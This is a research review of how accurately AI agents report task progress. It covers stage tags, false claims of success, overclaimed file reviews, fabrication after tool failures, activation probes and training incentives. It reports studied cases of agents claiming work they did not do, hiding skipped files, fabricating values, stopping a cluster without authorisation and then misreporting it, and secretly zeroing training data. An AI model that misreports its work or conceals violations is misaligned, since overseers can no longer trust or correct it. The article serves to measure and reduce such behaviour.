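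The study ran one model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking. At the highest fault level, it produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs on a customer-activation task, compared with 20% with the wrapper. Task success rose from 64% to 100% with the wrapper. On the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. Success on that task was already 96% without the wrapper.

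In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the agent that retried blindly. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the check. It probably overstates what a careful agent would gain on real services, because the baseline agent was told not to check and the test ran in a simulator with postconditions that the researchers wrote by hand.

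The wrapper would not catch the empty backup, because it tests the postcondition only when a response is ambiguous. The backup script returned no error, so the wrapper would pass its result on and the agent could still write "backup saved". To catch that message, developers would have to run the test after apparent successes too, at least before irreversible steps.

### The backup example, message by message

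Suppose the runtime took a snapshot at each of the three messages in the migration example, and one more at the start. A checker working through the finished run would get these results:

| Message | What the checker tests | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "backup saved" | The file contains the customer data, and a trial restore on a copy works | The file is empty and the backup script has ended | Reject |
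| "migration applied" | The new table holds every address from the starting snapshot, and the old column is gone | Both are true | Admit |
| "deployment succeeded" | Every server runs the new version and answers a test request | All do | Admit |

The first verdict depends on the script having ended. If the script had still been writing, the file could have been empty simply because it was early in the run, and a live checker would defer its verdict. "Saved" would still have been premature, so the claim should count as a mismatch in a training score either way.

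The second test needs a snapshot from before the migration and one from after. By the time the agent writes "migration applied", the old column no longer exists, and the new table alone can't show whether the migration truncated any addresses. The checker generally has to know the state before and after a change to verify a claim about it.

### Blocking a message and scoring it

A check can run during live work and hold back a message or the action that depends on it, or it can run on a recording to produce a training score. In the example, a live check stops the migration at the first message, and the agent can't write the other two unless it makes a real backup first. A check of the recording labels all three messages, but only after the old column is gone.

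A live check can read the current state instead of reconstructing a past one, but it has to finish before the agent's next action. A mistake can immediately stall good work by rejecting a true statement, or let a deletion go ahead by accepting a false one. Slow tests therefore make sense mainly for irreversible steps and for hand-offs, where another agent would otherwise build on a false report.

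Whether a live check can still prevent an effect depends on the action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates effects that a runtime can hold back until it is safe to release them from effects that have already reached an outside system, which the runtime can only track and compensate for. For example, deleting the column can wait for the backup test, but an email telling customers that the upgrade is finished can't be recalled once it is sent, and the best remaining option is to send a correction.

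A check used for training can take 14 seconds, and it can leave a message unscored if the evidence is inconclusive, but it needs the agent's original words. If a live check changes "backup saved" to "backup file is empty" before anyone reads it, the correction helps the engineer, but a scorer that sees only the edited version will credit the agent with a true statement it never made. A system that both corrects messages and scores them for training should store the original message and the first verdict before it changes anything.

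## How accurate mid-task reports are, compared with final ones

A run can contain a false status message and still end with a true final summary, or the other way round. If each run has one status message and one final summary, there are four possibilities, shown here for the migration example:

| | True final summary | False final summary |
|---|---|---|
| **True status message** | The agent reports a good backup, and its closing account is accurate | The agent reports a good backup, then claims a deployment that never finished |
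| **False status message** | The agent reports a backup that is empty, but its closing account admits that no usable backup exists | The agent reports a backup that is empty and repeats the claim at the end |

A check of final summaries misses errors in mid-task reports. For example, it passes a run in which the agent first reports an empty backup as good, then says at the end that the backup is empty.

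The rate of false final summaries is a poor guide to the rate of false status messages. If 10 of 100 runs end with a false summary, the number that contain a false status message could be anything from 0 to 100, so someone has to measure the mid-task messages separately.

### Stage tags in customer-service runs

Wang and colleagues did this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. They left the tasks and tools alone but told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

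- NEEDS_INFO while it is still gathering information
- READY when it is about to act and has changed nothing yet
- POST_OBS when it has changed something but the task is unfinished
- COMPLETED when nothing remains to be done

The researchers determined the correct tag by prefix replay, which rebuilds the environment state at each message. That state can't show whether the agent still needs information, so they accepted either of the first two tags until the state changed. A task counted as complete when the benchmark's tests of the environment passed. In 20 tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of the rule didn't check for the transfer, so it counted those tasks as complete from the first turn. The researchers found the error in an audit and replaced the rule.

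They ran eleven deployments, meaning models with particular serving settings, on the full set of 114 telecom tasks. Four deployments mostly ignored the instruction and reported at no more than 10.1% of the points where a tag was due. The other seven did so at 93.2% or more. Among those seven were four generations of OpenAI models, which had these shares of correct tags:

| Deployment | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
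|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The mid-task figures for gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 are well below the 25% expected from choosing among the four tags at random, so these models were making a systematic error. Gpt-6-astra was instead less accurate at the end of the task than in the middle. Two other recent deployments showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Gemini-3.8-flash was right 74.1% of the time mid-task and 63.8% after completion, and claude-opus-5, on 106 of the tasks, was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% after completion. The deployments differed in their reasoning settings as well as their age, so the study doesn't establish that newer models caused the change.

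The last two rows of the table show scores after the researchers removed a wrapper of JSON, a structured data format, from the models' replies. Gpt-6-astra had wrapped every reply this way, and gpt-5.6-sol about a third. The study's standard parser rejected the wrapped replies, so gpt-6-astra originally scored 0% at every stage. The corrected scores better measure whether the model picked the right stage, but a program that expected plain text would have received no usable report from gpt-6-astra.

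In the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags understated progress by naming a stage that comes before acting, and 10–18% claimed completion too early. Together, the published ranges imply that between 8% and 17% of all mid-task tags from gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 falsely claimed completion. That is still a lot, but far fewer than the headline accuracy of 5.8% suggests.

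Understating progress can also do damage. Suppose the migration agent has already deleted the old address column but tags its next message READY, a tag meaning nothing has changed yet. An engineer might think it is still safe to cancel the job, or might start the migration a second time.

The errors clustered in certain runs. Every mid-task tag was wrong in 67% of gpt-4.1 runs with at least two mid-task messages, and in the same share of such gpt-5.5 runs. These runs were concentrated in tasks where the customer's phone had several faults at once. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. For claude-sonnet-5, it fell from 30.5% in the first fifth of the mid-task period to 5.1% in the last, although the correct tag was the same throughout. One gpt-5.5 run succeeded even though it tagged both of its mid-task messages READY when the work was already under way.

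The errors after completion may have a fairly benign explanation. All of gpt-6-astra's wrong tags in those messages named an earlier stage. It never used COMPLETED after transferring a customer to a human (18 messages) or, in other tasks, before the customer had written something like "it works now" (42 messages). It tagged 65 of the remaining 75 messages correctly. A cautious human agent might also wait for the customer's confirmation before closing a case. Wang and colleagues point out that their test for confirmation only looks for keywords and doesn't establish that caution caused the errors.

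The "after completion" column covers only messages sent when the task really was complete, so it can't include a false claim of success and doesn't measure final summaries as a group. If an agent stops early and says everything is fixed, the study counts that message under whichever earlier stage the environment had reached. The drop from 88.9% to 5.8% for gpt-4.1 therefore compares finished work with unfinished work, and some of the messages about unfinished work were the last in their runs.

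### Scripted checkpoints in StageIF

Researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script supplies the whole history up to a checkpoint, including the assistant's earlier turns, and the model writes only the next response. Each scenario has four checkpoints where a report is due and one where the model should call a tool without reporting.

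When a report is due at a checkpoint, a model can fail by calling the next tool instead, replying without the tag, writing a malformed tag, or writing a well-formed tag that names the wrong stage. Only the last of these failures is a false statement about progress.

Seven of the nine planned deployments passed the study's identity checks. In six of them, the share of fully correct responses was 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points lower before the task was finished than at the end. For the seventh, gpt-5.5, the gap was 4.2 points, which could be due to chance. Deepseek-v4-pro, a typical case, was correct 81.9% of the time while waiting for information from the user, 5.8% when ready to act, 14.0% after the first of two steps and 75.0% at the end.

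Tags that gave the wrong stage explain only a small part of this. They made up at most 13.6% of responses at the checkpoint after the first step and under 2% at the others. In a later batch, at the two checkpoints where a tool was available or had just been used, 48.1% of responses called a tool when a report was due, 25.4% left the tag out, 10.7% had a malformed tag and 11.4% were fully correct. An agent that skips a report breaks its instructions but doesn't make a false statement.

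Reminding the model just before it responded helped little. Omissions fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, but about half of all responses were still tool calls, and the fully correct share rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%. Telling the model the correct stage did not generally close the gap either, so the models were not failing only because they couldn't tell how far the task had got.

In the same scripted histories, nine deployments produced a marker that was due only in the final reply 99.0% of the time. When the instructions asked for a stage tag throughout, the tag was right 97.8% of the time at the end but 43.7% before that. A plain sentence stating whether the task was still in progress did no better overall than the tag. These figures come close to a controlled comparison of mid-task and final reporting, but they measure whether the model delivered the right report, not how often it said something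 false.

Missing reports can cause problems if a program depends on them. In a separate test with live runs, the program ended the session whenever a reply had no tag. Missing tags stopped 22.7% of the runs, while false claims of completion stopped 1.6%.

One change of context did produce many false claims. At the checkpoint where the first step was done, the researchers removed the tool needed for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. The task was as unfinished as before, but across nine deployments the share of responses that claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The share of responses containing a report also rose, from 30.7% to 75.8%.

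The two changes were made together, so the 58-point rise reflects their combined effect. Wang and colleagues note that a model may have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do itself. A subagent that finishes its part of a larger job could likewise report "completed" and mean only that part, which would mislead an orchestrator that took it to mean the whole job was done. Separate fields for "my part is done" and "the whole task is done" would remove that ambiguity, although the study did not test them.

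Asking models again for their current stage recovered missing reports but did not correct false ones. When the researchers asked separately about replies that lacked a tag, the models answered correctly in 98.12% of 2,654 requests, all of them at the information-gathering stage. The researchers put the same question to models that had wrongly reported completion after the first step, and all 820 answers repeated the false claim. To verify "completed", a program has to check the environment, because the model is likely to give the same answer twice.

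### What the tags can tell us about status messages

A stage tag is much less specific than a message like "backup saved" because it gives only the stage of the whole task, not a file, version or condition. An agent could get every tag right and still report an empty backup as good, or write accurate sentences and attach the wrong tag. The study is therefore good evidence that models are unreliable at keeping a progress label up to date, but weaker evidence about how often their ordinary status messages are false.

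Other ways of asking for progress give very different results. In a study by Bishop and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, an agent operating app screens estimated its progress at every step. On 40 tasks, human annotators judged its estimates correct 87.4% of the time for progress and 97.3% for completion. Completion was again easier to report, but the gap was about 10 points. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Park and Choi (2026) of a single long-running agent loop. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles brought no measurable gain, so mid-task reports can also overstate progress.

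### False success in closing messages

Research on closing messages has mostly been designed to look for overstatement. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that the environment shows it failed. The main data were 9,876 τ²-bench runs from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani used word patterns to classify the closing messages of the failed runs, counting "Your refund has been processed" as a claim of success and "I'm unable to do that" as an honest failure. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with these classifications 91.5% of the time.

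False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and telecom is the only domain of this kind in the study, with just 15 cases. Across models, false success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length.

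The study found a higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email and shopping. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were recorded as "success". This figure excludes runs that stopped without recording a status, as well as two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish.

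Advani also tested whether other language models could spot false success by reading the run. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real success (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If reviewers checked the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would catch 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it did much worse when moved from airline tasks to retail tasks or the reverse.

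### Reviews that skip files

A run can also fail because the agent did only part of the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models for this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within the proprietary models' context limits, and nothing in the tasks was broken or missing.

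The coverage test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if a single line found only in that file appeared in its tool results. Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A model then judged each review against the list of skipped files. The review was misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The rate of misleading reviews in incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

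The false claims often hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, including a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

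Smyth and colleagues built the tasks to stress thorough review, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews of many files, not to agent work in general. The team developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Another experiment tested whether using subagents makes the reports more accurate. Six models did the same five tasks, with instructions either to use subagents for substantial parts of the work or not to use them. There were 600 runs under each instruction.

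| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. With delegation, incomplete reviews were more likely to mislead, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reviews were less common overall. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That is fair for incomplete reviews, but someone choosing how to set up a review would care more about the overall rate in the last row. Agents with subagents opened nearly all the files, so the remaining gaps were probably also smaller and easier to overlook.

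The experiment scored only the review that the main agent delivered, not the subagents' reports to it. A subagent might have falsely claimed to have read all its files, and the main agent might have repeated the claim in good faith. Or the main agent might have received an accurate report and dropped a qualification. These faults have different remedies, and the hand-off messages would show which one occurred.

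### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled real conversations between developers and coding agents from public projects and took one work report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's record, and 100 of those contained two or more.

The study's sample includes both final reports and reports that were followed by more work, but the study doesn't give separate rates for the two. The logs came from developers who chose to publish them, and the researchers present the figure as describing their sample, not all coding agents.

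The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the records from before the report. Its instructions list the kinds of error the researchers had found in other sessions. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for identifying unfaithful claims and one for identifying faithful ones, each accounting for both misses and false alarms. FaithDetector scored 93.06%, while the same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the simple request, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

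FaithDetector's result is much more encouraging than the judge results on τ²-bench. The tasks were different, and FaithDetector used a much newer model, so the older judges' failure is weak evidence about what current ones can do. FaithDetector needs only the records from before the report, so a developer could run it while a job is under way. But it still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and because it checks claims against the record, it can miss a mismatch.

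Larger field data cover only the problems that developers noticed. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions in *How coding agents fail their users*. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which the agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. Yang and colleagues add that this share has grown over time and that the method finds a false report only if the developer corrects it or objects. The share could therefore rise because agents misreport more, developers check more, or other problems become rarer.

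Yang and colleagues began their own analysis of error types with 1,221 of these annotated problems. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The stage tags mostly understated it, but this sample would tend to contain overstatements because developers have more reason to object when an agent claims too much than when it claims too little.

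Investigations of single models also provide evidence. Smyth and colleagues say that one such investigation, in which the research organisation Transluce examined a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, confirms that models claim actions they never took. They don't use it to estimate how often this happens.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these figures up and conclude that mid-task reports are worse than final ones, because 5.8% accuracy sounds worse than 37.24% of reports with an error. But the studies count different things:

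| Measure | What counts as an error | Share of what | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tags | A missing or wrong stage | Messages sent at a given stage | The environment |
| False success | A closing claim that a failed task succeeded | Failed runs | The environment |
| Misleading reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | Runs that skipped a file | The agent's record |
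| Unfaithful work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | The agent's record |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | A false report that the developer challenged | Noticed problems | The developer's objections |

Changing the denominator alone can reorder the results. False success made up 35.6% of τ²-bench failures in Advani's data but only 6.2% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Misleading reviews made up 80.4% of incomplete runs on OverclaimBench and 54.6% of all runs. For the coding reports, the published detector scores imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful, compared with more than one in three reports, because a long report has more chances to contain an error.

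Two of the studies used τ²-bench's telecom tasks, but their results are hard to compare because they tested different models and checked different kinds of statements. In one, gpt-4.1 chose the wrong mid-task tag or none about 94% of the time. In the other, false success made up only 3% of failures. Most of the wrong tags understated progress, and the measure of false success doesn't count errors of that kind, such as an agent wrongly saying that it hasn't started yet.

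An agent's status messages and final summaries could be equally accurate, and it could still send false status messages in far more runs than false summaries, because a run can have many status messages but only one summary. If each message and each summary had a 5% chance of being false, and the errors were independent, a run with ten status messages would have a 40% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5% for its summary. In practice the errors cluster, as the stage tags did, so the true figure would probably be lower than 40%.

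### A comparison within the same runs

A fair comparison would take mid-task and final reports from the same runs and check each against the environment when the agent sent it. Wang and colleagues scanned the literature and found no earlier study that compared the reliability of reports across the stages of a task this way. Their own study used tags rather than free statements.

Researchers comparing mid-task reports with final ones would need to match claims about the same thing. If an agent writes "backup saved" during the run, they should compare that with the claim about that backup in its final summary. Otherwise the summary might look more accurate only because it sticks to easier claims. They should count omissions separately and report results both per message and per run. They also need to keep failed runs in the sample, because those are the runs in which false claims of success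 occur.

Some runs should also have no special reporting instructions, because measuring can change how an agent communicates. In the StageIF tests, requiring a tag made two of the nine deployments 10 to 16 points less likely to send the user any message before finishing the task.

Suppose that such a study of 100 runs found the following (the figures are invented):

| | True final summary | False final summary |
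|---|---|---|
| **No false status message** | 78 | 4 |
| **At least one false status message** | 12 | 6 |

Here 18 runs contain a false status message and 10 end with a false summary, a difference of 8 points. The 12 runs in which only the status message is false matter more for deciding whether to check during the run, because even a perfect check of the final summaries would miss the false messages in all of them. Separate studies of status messages and final summaries could establish the totals of 18 and 10 but not the 12, which depends on how often both errors occur in the same run.

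τ²-bench would be a fairly cheap place to start. Researchers can already replay its runs to recover the environment state at each message, and its agents write ordinary sentences to the customer as well as any tags. Someone would still have to pick out the factual claims in those sentences and write a test for each kind.

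## Why agents report things that did not happen

When a check finds a mismatch, someone still has to work out where the false statement came from before they can fix the cause. In the migration example, four different histories could lie behind a false "backup saved":

| Source of the mismatch | What the agent's record shows |
|---|---|
| The tool misinformed the agent | The script printed "backup complete, 300 GB written", but the file is empty |
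| The agent misread a correct result | The script printed "finished, 0 of 412 tables copied", and the agent took "finished" to mean success |
| The agent asserted something it had not checked | The agent started the script in the background and never looked at its output or the file |
| The record showed the failure and the agent claimed success anyway | The script printed "login failed", the agent tried another password, and that failed too |

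The original example falls between the first and third rows. The script hid the failed login but never reported that the backup had worked.

### Telling the sources apart

A reviewer can start by checking whether any tool result before the message bears on the claim. If none does, the agent asserted something it had not checked. Otherwise, the reviewer compares the result with the environment state at that time. If the result was wrong, the agent got false information from the tool.

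A message that contradicts a correct result is harder to explain, because the agent may have misread the result or may have understood it and claimed success anyway. If the agent then retried a failed login or looked for a way around it, it had noticed the failure. Its written reasoning may also mention the failure, although models sometimes leave out what drove their answer. The reviewer can also rerun the last step with the failure stated more plainly. If the false claim disappears, the agent had probably misread the result.

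A mismatch between an agent's report and the recorded run shows that a statement was false, but deception also requires the agent to have represented the statement as false and sent it to mislead the reader. The mismatch may be an honest error, for example if the relevant tool result dropped out of the model's context when the program summarised the conversation. For this reason, *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem it studies as a conflict between the report and the recorded run, and says that this conflict is not evidence of intent.

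### Failures that the tool does not declare

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* measured how much fabrication depends on the status a tool returns. Its 1,024 questions are about fictional internal records, such as an account balance, that a model can get only from a tool. The experimenters forced the model to call the tool and returned an unusable result on every attempt. Timeouts and server errors came with the status "error", while the other six kinds of failure came with "ok".

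The main analysis used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose. The prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. A larger Gemini model judged an answer dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result could not support, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy. It judged 14.1% of answers dishonest, nearly all because they gave unsupported values.

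| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The study concludes that an agent reports a failure honestly when the tool flags it, and that fabrication comes largely from failures that are not flagged anywhere in the input. The data support the first claim well, at least for this model. The second claim is slightly too generous to the model, because a result that reads "[REDACTED]" shows that the value is missing, regardless of the status.

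The 14.1% also mixes two of the four sources, because the study counts both misread results and claims made without evidence as fabrication. An agent that reads missing data as zero, or passes on a corrupted string as the balance, has misread its result, while one that makes up a balance of $4,182.30 has no evidence for its claim.

When the prompt required the model to write a line saying whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. On the same questions, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. The model could therefore recognise most of these failures when it had to say whether one had occurred. The researchers also examined prompts from nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool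 fails.

Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so these figures don't measure how often the model would write "FAILED" after a good result. The researchers also compared the judge's labels with a person's on only 30 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model.

### Failures that the agent can see

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It tested six models on 100 short tasks, each with a plainly visible failure such as a missing attachment, a crashed test run or denied access. Each model was given the user's request and the failed tool result, then wrote its response. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed that something had succeeded.

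The agents made false claims mostly in response to certain kinds of request. The tasks were split evenly among requests that were neutral, were urgent, came from a user who expected a particular answer, forced a choice, or pressed the agent to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, the rate of false claims was 85.0% for forced choices and near zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests. Those models' overall rate of 28.5% implies a rate of somewhat under 58% for requests to conceal.

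The two studies therefore agree that, given an ordinary request, a model that can see a failure usually reports it. The exception is when the request leaves little room to do so. The tasks also differed between kinds of request, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in reporting. A model that picks an option because the user insisted on one may also be complying more than trying to mislead anyone.

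Status messages can create the same pressure even without a demanding user. If a progress form accepts only "pass" or "fail", an agent whose tests never ran cannot answer accurately. A "not run" option would fix this and be easy to add.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two remedies. The overall rate fell from 22.8% to 9.3% with an instruction not to make unsupported claims. It fell to 0.8% with what they call an evidence contract, a format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8% with the contract, so the models were not simply refusing to help. But the benchmark contains only failed tasks, so it can't show whether the contract would make agents doubt real successes.

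### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Xu and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, to estimate the risk that an agent will falsely report a task as completed. The probe combines activations from the first step of a run, the last few steps and the current step.

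The probe was trained and tested on 3,210 runs by three fairly small open models, 940 of which ended in a false report of completion. Its AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.934, compared with 0.825 to 0.844 for the best language-model judge. While runs were still under way, the probe's risk estimates were also higher on average for those that later ended in a false report. However, all the false reports came from tasks set up to fail, while the accurate reports included many ordinary successes. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from recognising that a task is obstructed, which is easier than predicting a false report.

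When the risk passes 0.5, the system interrupts the agent and asks it to check whether its evidence supports the progress it claims, whether any access failed, and whether it must disclose a substitute source. The system can interrupt up to three times during a run, and a separate audit takes place before the final report.

With the audits, false reports from Qwen3-8B under a neutral prompt fell from 73.6% to 16.4%. Across two models and three prompts, the average fall was 40.6 percentage points. The results for the other model, Gemma3-12B, suggest that the mid-run audits matter:

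| Audits used with Gemma3-12B | False reports of completion |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Mid-run only | 35.7% |
| Final only | 30.7% |
| Both | 17.2% |

Xu and colleagues labelled only the final reports, so their study does not show whether the status messages also became more accurate. The main comparisons also leave out audits at random or fixed times, which would show how much of the gain comes from the probe rather than from the audits themselves.

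*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studies agents that act without authorisation and then misreport what they did. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the agent may stop a computing cluster. In one run, the agent read that it was not allowed to stop a cluster that another team had reserved, and stopped it anyway. It wrote in its reasoning that it had broken the rules, then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running. The owner refused, and the agent's final report treated the cluster as one it had been unable to stop.

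Here the record, the reasoning and the report together are fairly strong evidence that the agent had registered what it did. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 1,081 runs in which an agent had read the relevant fact before acting without authorisation. The final report was false in 70% of runs with a late permission request and 8% of the others. That difference overstates the link between late requests and false reports, because one model, Muse-Glimmer, made many late requests and misreported about equally often with or without them. When the researchers compared similar runs, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

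Inserting an accurate log of the agent's actions just before the report lowered the rate of false reports after late requests only from 80% to 71%, so missing information explains few of these false reports.

It is less clear that every model had information showing that its report was false. A probe recovered the decisive fact at a rate of 0.94 in Muse-Glimmer but only 0.03 in gpt-oss, although gpt-oss mentioned permissions in its reasoning in 91% of these cases. A probe can miss information that a model has, so the low rate doesn't prove that gpt-oss lacked the fact. But it is a reason not to call all these reports lies in the ordinary sense, as Fayyazi and colleagues do.

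### When a reminder backfires

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested requests added just before the final report, including a generic reminder to re-check the report against the actions the agent had executed. They label this reminder as having increased lies, but they don't say by how much, in which models, or over how many runs. Without those details, the result is only a reason to test such reminders before relying on them.

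A different prompt, their own paraphrase of the evidence contract, did increase false reports by gpt-oss, from 16% to 42% over 295 runs. But the same prompt reduced Muse-Glimmer's false reports from 80% to 31% over 151 runs.

One gpt-oss run suggests that requiring an agent to fill in a field can lead it to make a false statement about something it would otherwise leave out. The agent had used a colleague's personal access token. It didn't mention this when asked simply for a report, but when it had to fill in a field for limitations, it wrote that no step had run into a policy violation.

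This is consistent with the good results for Xu and colleagues' audits and the original evidence contract. Those studies used different models and blocked tasks, where an honest report admits that the work isn't done, whereas an agent that has broken a rule has to report its own violation. All of these experiments tested closing reports or single responses, so developers would have to test any reminder separately on status messages.

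In *The Agent Knew*, the most reliable remedy for misreported violations was to prevent the violations. A system that screened each proposed action and asked an approver after repeated alarms cut the share of runs with a misreported violation from 9.6% to 1.1% across three models.

### Whether training rewards the appearance of completion

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that reasoning models may learn during training to lie about finishing a task because doing so can earn a high reward. OpenAI measured how often its models were deceptive in typical ChatGPT conversations and found deception in 4.8% of responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model, compared with 2.1% from GPT-5 with reasoning.

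Those models are now out of date, but developers have continued to report the problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document published in June 2026, describes a model that edited a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI, the model knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had been written to assign the expected answer, and that the integral it claimed to have computed had never produced that result. Fayyazi and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test in which a model secretly replaced data in a training run with zeros and reported no errors. It disclosed the change only when asked directly.

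If OpenAI is right about what information the model had, the equation case belongs with claims made despite contrary evidence. Someone reading only the draft could not have told it from a careless claim. The important evidence was the script, which showed that no computation had taken place.

Training could plausibly cause false reports, because an outcome reward can reinforce a false message in a run that succeeds, and a grader who sees only a confident report may reward a run that fails. But none of these cases establishes that training was the cause. In the prompt experiments, the models may have answered without evidence because their instructions asked for an answer and offered no way to report failure. The same behaviour could also come from a habit learned in training, or from both causes together.

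Smyth and colleagues, who found many misleading file reviews using OverclaimBench, say they did not test whether training was a cause. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for the result and the other for accurate reporting too. Comparing the two copies' false messages on new tasks would show whether the reward affected false reporting.

### Which sources a penalty could reach

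Penalizing an agent for reports that don't match what happened works best for claims the agent could have checked, because it can avoid the penalty by checking first. The penalty misses lucky guesses, so a developer who wants to discourage guessing also has to score whether the record supported the message.

A penalty can also reduce misreadings, because the agent already had the correct information. Clearer tool output may be a simpler fix, though. Replacing "finished, 0 of 412 tables copied" with "backup failed" is easier than training every agent to notice the zero.

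Claims of success made despite a visible failure are an obvious thing to penalize in training, and the trajectory usually contains the evidence needed. Developers should also remove any instruction or report format that requires the agent to report success, because otherwise the penalty would train the agent to disobey its instructions.

When a tool gives a convincing false result, the main remedy is to repair the tool. Penalizing the agent could teach it to seek a second source or to write "the tool reported success", but would also punish it for a message that the available evidence supported. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* proposes converting undeclared failures into declared ones before they reach the model. The paper predicts that this would reduce dishonest answers but does not test it. In the migration example, the backup script would have to report the failed login and return an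 error if the file was empty.

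## Assigning a penalty to the message that earned it

A checker that compares each status message with the environment state identifies which message was false. The most common training method loses that information, because it adds up a run's rewards and penalties and applies a single number to everything the agent wrote.

### How the group-relative method scores a run

The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares an agent's attempts at the same task with one another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula for the advantage of run *i*:

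*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *rᵢ* is the run's total reward. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with large and small differences in reward on the same scale. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

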